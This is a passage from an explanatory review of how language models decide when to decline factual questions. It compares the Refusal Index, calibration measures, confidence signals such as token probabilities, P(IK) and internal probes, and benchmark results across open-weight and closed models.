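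| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | 8% | 41% | 14% | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

Gemma's interval does not contain its own estimate, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

The closed models have no advantage as a group, with an average index of 0.335 against 0.339 for the open-weight models. The closed group contains the two highest values and also the lowest, and without the two Claude models its average drops to 0.24. Claude's lead over the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, is uncertain because Qwen's interval overlaps those of both Claude models. Attempted accuracy is higher for the closed models, averaging 33 per cent against 25 per cent for the open-weight ones, but that gap reflects knowledge and caution as well as discrimination.

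A model can have a high index and still decline the wrong number of questions. Out of every hundred questions, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 15, about nine correctly and six incorrectly. The appendix does not report its forced answers, but running the copula formula backwards from the published figures gives an estimate. Sonnet 4 would have got about 17 of the 85 declined questions right (between 13 and 21, given the interval for its index), so it withheld roughly twice as many right answers as it gave. GPT-4.1 gave 34 right answers and about 60 wrong ones, and it would probably have got one of the six questions it declined right. GPT-4.1 could answer more of the questions correctly, about 35 per cent against Sonnet 4's 26, but Sonnet 4 was better at separating the questions it could answer correctly from those it could not.

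Using averaged index values, Pan and colleagues found only a weak relation between the index and accuracy, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between models (R² of about 0.24). In the table above there is almost no relation (R² of about 0.01). Neither figure shows whether models with more knowledge decline better, because accuracy here depends heavily on caution. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 2 per cent accuracy reflects its 93 per cent abstention rate more than its memory. Forced accuracy on all the questions would be a better measure of knowledge.

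Model family predicted the index better than size or accuracy did. Both Claude models and every Qwen model except Qwen3-235B did better than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse. Pan and colleagues attribute this to differences in training. However, the pattern rests on very few models. Four of the nine families have only one model in the test, and in two others, Gemini and GLM, the larger model's index is at least twice the smaller one's.

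The other four datasets cover only five open-weight models, so they can't help compare open models with closed ones. PreciseWikiQA, a set of 2,000 questions generated from Wikipedia, tests memory, as SimpleQA does. All five models had a higher index on it than on SimpleQA, with an average of 0.48. The other three datasets come from FaithEval, which gives the model a text to read with each question. The average index was 0.56 when the text supported a false statement, 0.32 when the evidence for the answer was missing, and 0.24 when documents contradicted each other. Mistral Large ranked first of the five on missing evidence and last on false statements.

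Such reversals make it doubtful that the index captures one general ability. Across eight test settings, the index's rankings of models had an agreement of 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random rankings score 0.25. Rankings by accuracy had an agreement of 0.87. However, when Pan and colleagues statistically removed the effects of accuracy and abstention rate, the index reached 0.49, while no other measure exceeded 0.39.

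### Lucky guesses and missing memories

A forced answer can be right by luck, and the chance of that depends on the type of question. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested six leading models on questions about documents they could not see, and told them to guess if unsure. On yes/no questions, blind guessing should succeed half the time. If model F's test had consisted of such questions, 20 of its 24 correct forced answers could have come from guessing.

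Multiple-choice tests need the same correction. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o would have got roughly 60 per cent of its declined questions right. A model choosing from four options would get the same score if it knew about 47 per cent of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest. The answers to SimpleQA questions are names, dates and numbers, so blind guesses are less likely to be right.

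Educated guesses are harder to classify. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. If a model had only the name to go on, declining the question would be sensible, but the four-cell table would count it as an over-refusal.

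A wrong forced answer is also weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storing a fact from recalling it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the preceding passage. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer four questions about it, with two phrasings in each direction (where a band first played, and which band first played there). They asked each question eight times, and more than half of the gradable replies had to be correct.

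The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 per cent. Letting them reason before answering reduced that share to 11 or 12 per cent. The phrasing of a question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but its direction did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. Where a forced-answer test places the limit of a model's knowledge therefore depends on whether the model may reason and on the direction of the question.

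A model may store facts that it fails to produce even after many attempts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open-weight models, and trained a classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was right. On 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Such a fact is of no practical use to someone who wants an answer, so declining was the right choice, but a researcher studying what the model has stored would count the fact as present.

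### One draw per question, and an assumed curve

Calderon and colleagues collected eight replies to each question, while the Refusal Index uses one decision to decline and one answer. If a model gives the right year for the railway at Ely 60 per cent of the time, a refusal on that question will look like an over-refusal in 60 per cent of tests and a justified refusal in the rest.

This randomness pulls the index down. An ideal model, whose probability of declining each question exactly equals its probability of getting it wrong, has a Refusal Index of 1 by definition. But if these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then with a single draw for each question, only a third of the questions will be both declined and wrong, compared with a quarter by chance, and the estimate will be about 0.48. The method assumes fixed cut-offs, so it counts random variation in the replies as poor judgement.

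Real models are probably more consistent than this. Pan and colleagues found that when a model answered the same question under two prompts, the two answers were both right or both wrong more than 90 per cent of the time. But the two will often match in this way on a test where most answers are wrong. They also report that how often Qwen3-32B refused a question over repeated samples separated its right and wrong answers very well, with discrimination above 0.91, although its index on SimpleQA is only 0.34. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so randomness may explain only part of the contrast. Randomness is still a reason not to read an index of 0.5 as halfway to perfect, and to be careful when comparing models if some vary their replies more than others.

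The Gaussian copula is harder to check because it can match almost any table of four counts exactly. The hidden correlation in Pan and colleagues' method is a tetrachoric correlation, and *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) notes that the four cells determine it uniquely, apart from extreme cases such as an empty cell. Pan and colleagues found that the copula fitted the four counts better on average than three other curves, but a good fit was guaranteed, so it isn't evidence for the copula.

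*Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data* (Moss and Grønneberg, 2023) shows how much depends on the choice of curve. Without an assumption about the copula, even a table with ten categories on each side leaves a wide range of possible correlations. The four-cell table has only two categories on each side. It is compatible with any rank correlation from −0.29 to 0.99 for model E, and from −0.77 to 0.89 for model F. The low ends of these ranges require odd behaviour, such as a model coming closest to declining the questions it is most likely to get right, among those it answers. The counts cannot rule this out because they contain no information about the order of questions within a cell.

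If the copula is about equally wrong for all models, it affects comparisons between them less than it affects the exact value of the index. The four cells do not depend on the copula, so publishing the index together with each model's forced accuracy on the questions it declined would let readers compare models without assuming a copula.

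## How a model estimates whether it knows an answer

To decline the right questions, a model needs some sign that its answer would be wrong. Researchers have looked for such signs in the probabilities a model assigns to its words, how consistently it answers a repeated question, its own judgement of whether it is right, the confidence it states, and its internal activity. Each signal provides some information about errors but misses particular kinds of error.

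Researchers can measure some signals that the model can't use. For example, they can measure agreement among ten replies only after collecting all ten, so that agreement can't influence the decision to decline in any one of them. Measuring a signal also doesn't show whether the model's refusals follow it.

### Word probabilities and repeated answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. This product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

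A model may split its probability among several ways of stating the same fact. Suppose a user asks who the first president of the United States was, and the model assigns 50 per cent to "Washington", 40 per cent to "George Washington" and 10 per cent to other people. The model gives Washington a total probability of 90 per cent, but its most likely answer has a probability of only 50 per cent. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* and found that their answer probabilities were poorly calibrated.

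Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem by labelling the possible answers with letters, so that the model only had to pick a letter. Their largest model, built at Anthropic with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question. Calibration became much worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely. Choosing that option resembles refusing to answer, so a model can judge the listed answers well and still reject them all too rarely.

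Another way to deal with differences in wording is to ask the same question repeatedly. If a model answers the question about the railway at Ely ten times and six replies give 1845, in whatever words, the agreement is 60 per cent. When the model picks each token at random according to its probability, this share estimates the total probability of 1845 across all phrasings.

Generating ten replies takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *The First Token Knows* (2026) examines a measure that needs only one reply, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over the first token of the answer. However, this measure could miss doubt that arises later, for instance if the first token was "18" and only the next one separated 1845 from 1847. The paper recommends setting the threshold separately for each subject area.

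None of these measures catches a mistake that the model makes consistently. If most of the text it learned from gave the wrong year for the railway, the model would probably assign that year a high probability and repeat it in all ten replies.

### The model's judgement of its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues also had models check their own answers. After a model proposed an answer, a second prompt showed it the question and the answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model assigned to "(A)" P(True). For their largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50 per cent were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

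Self-checking worked poorly when the prompt contained no worked examples, with P(True) usually close to 50 per cent and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples improved the calibration. On questions with short answers, the model also judged answers better when the prompt listed five of its own answers to the same question. Part of the difficulty may be that a model rates its own mistakes as plausible. Models of every size were better at judging answers that smaller models had written.

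P(True) requires an answer to check. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They gave the model an extra output for this number, sampled 30 answers to each training question, and used the share of correct answers as the target. After training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest model reached a discrimination of 0.86 on new TriviaQA questions. Discrimination fell to 0.69 on programming tasks, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage.

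P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18 per cent. It rose to 78 per cent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had not included any such articles.

A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different text and compared them on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46 per cent on the questions only A got right and 41 per cent on those only B got right. Model B's average was 48 per cent on the questions only B got right and 41 per cent on the others. A measure of general difficulty would have been higher on the same set of questions for both models.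 P(IK) therefore partly reflected what each model itself knew, but the difference was only five to seven points.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. This figure is often useless, especially from small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of token probabilities in a single reply separates right from wrong answers considerably better than the stated percentage does.

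The confidence number a model states may still draw on a more informative internal estimate. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) altered and blocked parts of a model's internal activity and found that the model formed an estimate while answering, stored it just after the answer, and retrieved it when prompted for a number. The stored estimate also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified internal components that inflate stated confidence, and altering them substantially improved calibration.

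Researchers disagree about which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that favoured stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement among answers, and shows that the choice of evaluation measure can change which signal looks better even when the answers are identical. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives an example from GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, on 50 very hard science questions. Agreement among answers correlated most strongly with being right (0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)). But stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to decline. Averaged over all abstention rates, the share of wrong answers among those given was 0.30 with stated confidence and 0.44 with agreement. With only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

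### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal activity instead of its words. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that learns from examples which patterns of activity go with right answers and which with wrong ones. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the replies change.

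Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active mainly on known names of all four types, such as LeBron James. Another was active mainly on unknown names, such as the invented player Wilson Brown.

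Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the model's ability to produce that feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced them slightly, and the model then invented facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which use that attention to retrieve facts about it. Recognition therefore seems to affect recall as well as the decision to answer.

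Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit (a group of connected features) is active by default and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for well-known people and things suppress this circuit, and the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin does not suppress it, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

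This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model doesn't know the particular fact. The name may suppress the default refusal, and the model then produces a plausible guess. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

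The evidence for this circuit comes from a handful of prompts and one model. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the findings may be artefacts of the tools. Results from Ferrando's group on other models make the general account more credible.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of error weakens the usual signals. They gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 incomplete sentences about people and things, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may continue with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Obama's name so often appears near Chicago. To find such errors, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger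 than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

| Signal in Llama 3 8B | Discrimination between right answers and unassociated errors | Discrimination between right answers and associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The signals detected unassociated errors well, but on associated errors token probability did no better than chance, and agreement among repeated answers also did poorly. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. Part of the contrast arises because they defined associated errors by their resemblance to right answers on one measure. But the probes on the last token and on the name, which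 did not use that measure, also performed much worse on associated errors. After a model was trained to decline, it did so for 82 per cent of unassociated errors but only 33 per cent of associated ones.

Associated errors are more common for famous subjects. They made up 1 per cent of Llama's answers about the least-viewed group of Wikipedia subjects and 14 per cent of its answers about the most-viewed group. Unassociated errors made up 94 per cent and 34 per cent, respectively. A test of obscure names is therefore likely to make these signals look more reliable than they would be on questions about famous people.

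### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A model may also be confident about a question that has no answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, compared this failure with ordinary mistakes in five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from SelfAware, a dataset of factual questions and questions with no definite answer. For each model, they fell into three groups: answerable questions it got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

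Wagner then trained simple classifiers on either the model's answer confidence or its hidden state. Answer confidence combined the average probability of the answer's tokens with the spread of probabilities at its first token. The hidden state was the model's internal activity at the end of the question, before it had written anything. For each of these inputs, one classifier learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, and another learned to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The table shows how well each classifier separated the two groups.

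| Model | Right or wrong, from answer confidence | Right or wrong, from hidden state | Answerable or not, from answer confidence | Answerable or not, from hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

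Answer confidence mainly tracked whether an answer was right and was a much weaker indicator of whether the question had an answer. The hidden state contained both kinds of information in the three larger models. However, the probe trained on answerability scored right and wrong answers nearly the same. In Gemma 2 2B, its average score was 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong ones and −0.90 for unanswerable questions. Average answer confidence, on a similar scale, was 0.77, −0.23 and −0.05 for the same three groups.

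These averages show why a single threshold on either score works badly. Wrong answers and unanswerable questions have similar answer confidence, so a confidence threshold rejects both at similar rates. Someone who can tolerate some wrong answers but hardly any replies to unanswerable questions would have to set it high and lose many right answers. An answerability threshold would remove the unanswerable questions but let through most of the wrong answers.

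Wagner tested this by allowing models to answer at most 15 per cent of the unanswerable questions and at most 50 per cent of the questions they would get wrong. With a threshold on answer confidence alone, Llama 3.1 8B met both limits but gave only 5 of the 16 right answers available in the test. With one threshold on each score, it gave 12. A single threshold on a score that combines both signals can also work, and it gave 13 right answers. But a combined score does not show how much of the remaining risk comes from wrong answers and how much from unanswerable questions. The test was also small, and on three of the five models the pair of thresholds was not shown to meet both limits.

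The near-perfect scores for answerability are misleading too. SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from the others in topic and vocabulary, and a classifier that used only the words of the question, without a language model, scored 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. There the hidden-state classifiers scored a moderate 0.69 to 0.73, still above the 0.59 from the words alone and the 0.50 to 0.58 from answer confidence.

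Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions did not make it good at telling which questions contained one. It objected to 74 per cent of the questions that did, but also to 57 per cent of those that did not. Wagner then used the prompt only for the 35 per cent of questions that the probe rated most likely to contain a false assumption. The model now objected to 42 per cent of the questions with false assumptions and 14 per cent of the sound ones. It caught fewer false assumptions, but its objections were much more often justified.

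A model can have useful information about whether a question is answerable and still answer one that isn't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open-weight models just before they wrote their first token, comparing each model's preference for tokens that begin a refusal with its preference for all others. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average discrimination of 0.81, but it still favoured an answer on 27 per cent of the unanswerable ones. Components that pushed toward answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed toward abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read these components separately chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the models' own preference.

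This order differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal comes first and recognition suppresses it. The models, the questions or the methods could explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, the only errors possible on tests such as SimpleQA. The relevant figures for those tests are the ones in Wagner's table for right and wrong answers. The hidden-state figures for these range from 0.59 to 0.88, well below the near-perfect ones for answerability.

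### Reading these signals in closed models

An outsider can read some of these signals in a closed model, depending on what its developer's interface returns. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, classifies confidence measures by the access they require. The table below does the same for the signals above.

| Signal | What a researcher needs | Closed model in which researchers have read it |
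|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One written reply | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Agreement among answers | Several written replies | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Token probability | Probabilities from the interface | GPT-4o mini |
| P(True) | Probabilities from the interface | GPT-4.1 mini |
| P(IK) from a trained output | The weights | Anthropic's own models, by its staff |
| Probes and features | The weights | Claude 3.5 Haiku, by Anthropic's staff |

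*I-CALM* (2026) obtained GPT-4o mini's token probabilities through OpenAI's interface. If a developer doesn't return these probabilities, outsiders see only the model's written replies. They can still approximate P(True) by asking the model many times whether an answer is true and counting how often it says yes, but this takes more work and gives a coarser estimate.

Probes need a model's weights, so Cheang and colleagues could not include closed models in their study. If a closed model is better at declining questions than an open-weight one, outsiders cannot check whether it has a better internal estimate of what it knows or makes better use of an equally good one.

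Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one can mislead if the two are measured with different signals. On the CREPE questions, Wagner found that the discrimination of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.73 using its hidden state and 0.53 using its answer confidence. If one researcher reported the first figure for an open-weight model and another reported the second for a closed one, the gap would look like a difference between the models, even though a single model can produce both figures.

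Using the same signal for every model is fairer, but the comparison then also depends on how well each model reports the information it has. When Wagner asked models directly whether they could answer the SelfAware questions, discrimination between answerable and unanswerable questions was 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the Qwen models. The hidden states of all these models separated the two groups almost equally well, at 0.97 to 0.99. If the Qwen models had been closed, an outsider might have concluded that they contained much less information than Gemma about which questions have answers.

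## Whether models that decline well are also better calibrated

A model that declines well is not necessarily well calibrated. It can decline the right questions while the percentages it attaches to its answers are far off. A model can also attach the right percentages to its answers without ever declining.

Suppose two models, G and H, take the same 100-question test. Each can correctly answer 45 of the 50 easier questions and 10 of the 50 harder ones. A researcher asks both models to give their confidence as a percentage with every answer, and later makes H answer the questions it declined.

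| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easier questions (45 right) | Answers, stating 90% | Answers, stating 99% |
| 50 harder questions (10 right) | Answers, stating 20% | Declines, but states 95% when forced to answer |
| Right, wrong, declined | 55, 45, 0 | 45, 5, 50 |
| Net score | 10 | 40 |

G is perfectly calibrated and never declines. A user who ignores every answer G gives with less than 50 per cent confidence gets 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, the same as from H. A user who sees the answers without the percentages gets 40 more wrong answers from G than from H. H declines the right questions, but its percentages are too high by 9 points on the easier questions and 75 points on the harder ones.

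If the researcher had checked only the answers H chose to give, H's percentages would have been off by 9 points instead of an average of 42. Declining can therefore make a model look better calibrated, because its worst percentages never appear. To compare calibration fairly, every model must answer every question.

Some real models resemble G. The models that Wang and colleagues tested often stated useful confidence levels, but kept answering despite heavy penalties for mistakes.

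### SimpleQA's two calibration tests

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024 to measure accuracy and refusals, and also used it to test calibration. About a third of the answers are dates, a quarter are people and 15 per cent are numbers. As a check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference answer 94.4 per cent of the time. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of the questions are faulty. Some are ambiguous, and reputable websites disagree on the answers to others, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. The grading program seems reliable, since Wei and colleagues disagreed with only two of the 300 grades they checked by hand.

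In the first calibration test, Wei and colleagues asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0 to 100 per cent. They sorted the answers into 15 bands of stated confidence and measured how often the answers in each band were right. In the second test, they asked each question 100 times, with a setting that lets replies vary, and took the most common answer. A calibrated model should be right on 70 per cent of the questions where that answer comes up 70 times. They grouped answers by matching the text, so differences in wording could make the model look less sure than it was.

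Researchers have published calibration results for four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. All four overstated their confidence, although answers with higher stated confidence were more often right. o1-preview was well calibrated on a second measure, how often it gave the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Its most common answers were right about as often as their frequency implied.

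In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), better calibration did not go with a higher abstention rate. The larger models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, were better calibrated than their smaller counterparts, o1-mini and GPT-4o mini. But o1-preview declined only 9.2 per cent of the questions, compared with 28.5 per cent for o1-mini, and the two GPT-4o models both declined about 1 per cent.

The study's refusal and calibration results are hard to connect, because the calibration prompt asked for a best guess and did not mention declining. Wei and colleagues recorded refusals for four Claude models, including the two that declined most often, but published no calibration results for them.

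Newer tests have replaced SimpleQA's accuracy and refusal results. Google's *SimpleQA Verified* keeps 1,000 of the original questions, with duplicates and wrong reference answers removed and the topics rebalanced. Neither its F-score nor AA-Omniscience's net score takes a model's stated confidence into account, so newer evidence on calibration comes from separate studies.

### Refusals and stated confidence in nine models

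*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) recorded refusals and stated confidence for three closed and six open-weight models on SimpleQA. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers across bands of confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

| Model | Access | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
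| GPT-4o | Closed | 35% | 8% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 20% | 6% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open-weight | 7% | 9% | 0.63 |
| QwQ 32B | Open-weight | 8% | 4% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 8% | 7% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 13% | 16% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 6% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-weight | 5% | 33% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | Open-weight | 5% | 21% | 0.81 |

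The models that declined more often tended to have larger calibration errors (a correlation of 0.63), but this does not mean that declining harms calibration. The error is more closely related to accuracy (a correlation of −0.87), because a model that knows less will have a larger error even if it states the same confidence. For example, if a model claims 90 per cent confidence in every answer, its calibration error is 0.55 when it gets 35 per cent of the questions right and 0.85 when it gets 5 per cent right.

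Easier questions have the opposite effect. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o got 90 per cent right with a calibration error of 0.07, while Gemma 2 9B got 70 per cent right with an error of 0.23. Both models declined very few questions.

Chhikara also repeated the SimpleQA test with four possible answers to choose from. Gemma 2 9B's abstention rate fell from 33 to 2 per cent, but its calibration error also fell, from 0.80 to 0.37. Its calibration improved mainly because choosing from a list raised its accuracy from 5 to 46 per cent.

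The closed models had a smaller average error than the open-weight ones (0.60 compared with 0.75), but two of the three closed models were also the most accurate in the test. GPT-4o mini, the third, had a larger error than Llama 4 Scout or QwQ 32B, although it was slightly more accurate than either. The models weren't forced to answer the questions they declined, so the figures also don't show which models declined the right ones.

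### ConfidenceBench

Newer closed models were the subject of a test by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them. The questions fall into four equal groups:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
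- Calculations with several steps, where one slip produces a plausible wrong answer.
- Recall of a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- Facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Only the word-recall questions resemble those in SimpleQA. For every question, the model had to choose one of four options and state the probability that its choice was right.

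The main measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80 per cent confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. A model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it assigns to being right, so overstating or understating its confidence worsens that score. A model that guesses at random, with a 25 per cent chance of being right, and states 25 per cent each time has an expected score of 0.1875.

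The table shows selected results, averaged over three runs. The human was one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error | Replies with no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76% | 0.069 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 83% | 0.086 | 0% |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 71% | 0.053 | 0% |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 77% | 0.067 | 4% |
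| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 71% | 0.083 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69% | 0.198 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 61% | 0.188 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 58% | 0.169 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55% | 0.344 | 0% |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than random guessing with 25 per cent confidence. The Brier score depends on accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration, so these results alone don't show that the models were poorly calibrated. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that always states 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25.

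It is more useful to compare each model's score with what it would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. For Claude Opus 4.6 that would have been about 0.18, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro about 0.14. Both actually scored 0.103, so Opus gained more from varying its confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate to begin with. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 or so it would have got by stating 55 per cent every time.

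ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted any reply without a usable answer as a refusal and scored it as a random choice with 25 per cent confidence. Most refusals came from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models on the word-recall questions, usually because the model would not reproduce copyrighted text. These are policy refusals and reveal nothing about whether the model knew the word. GPT-5 Nano had the highest rate but still got a better Brier score than most of the Claude models, none of which refused.

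The Claude and Gemini 3.1 models answered every question and expressed doubt by stating lower confidence. These eight models include both the best and the worst calibrated of the 15, so whether a model answers every question does not indicate how well calibrated it is. Stated confidence was also sometimes too low. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25 per cent but were right considerably more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others.

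The prompt probably explains why the Claude models never declined. It required them to answer with one of four letters and gave them another way to express doubt. Claude Sonnet 4 declined most SimpleQA questions when Pan and colleagues allowed it to.

Claude Sonnet 4 is also the closest real example of model H. It tied for the highest Refusal Index of the 16 models that Pan and colleagues tested, but had the second-worst Brier score on ConfidenceBench. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two tests use different kinds of questions and Sonnet 4's low accuracy contributed to its poor Brier score. Sonnet 4 ranked twelfth of 15 on calibration error.

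### The 0.85 correlation with the Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues describe their index as highly consistent with calibration methods based on repeated sampling, citing its 0.85 correlation with their measure of discrimination from 100 replies per question. This supports using the index in place of repeated sampling, which takes more compute, but it is weak evidence that models that decline well also state accurate percentages.

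Both measures come from refusals, so we would expect them to correlate strongly if both work, whatever confidence percentages the models would state. Pan and colleagues describe the sampling method as following SimpleQA, but Wei and colleagues counted how often the most common answer appeared, not how often a model declined.

Both measures also capture discrimination rather than calibration, so neither can show whether a model's percentages are too high or too low.

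In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Pan and colleagues estimated Qwen3-32B's confidence in three ways: with a probe on its internal activity, with a separate model that read its written reasoning, and from how often it chose to answer. All three separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but their calibration errors were 0.10, 0.04 and 0.12. The first two made the model look well calibrated, while the third made it look overconfident.

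How often a model answers is also a doubtful measure of its confidence, because it depends partly on the model's threshold for answering. Suppose a model gives an answer a 60 per cent chance of being right and answers whenever that chance is above 50 per cent. If asked 100 times, it will answer every time, so this method assigns it 100 per cent confidence. If it is right on 60 per cent of such questions, it will look overconfident by 40 points, although its own estimate was correct.

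### Refusals that follow stated confidence more closely than the truth

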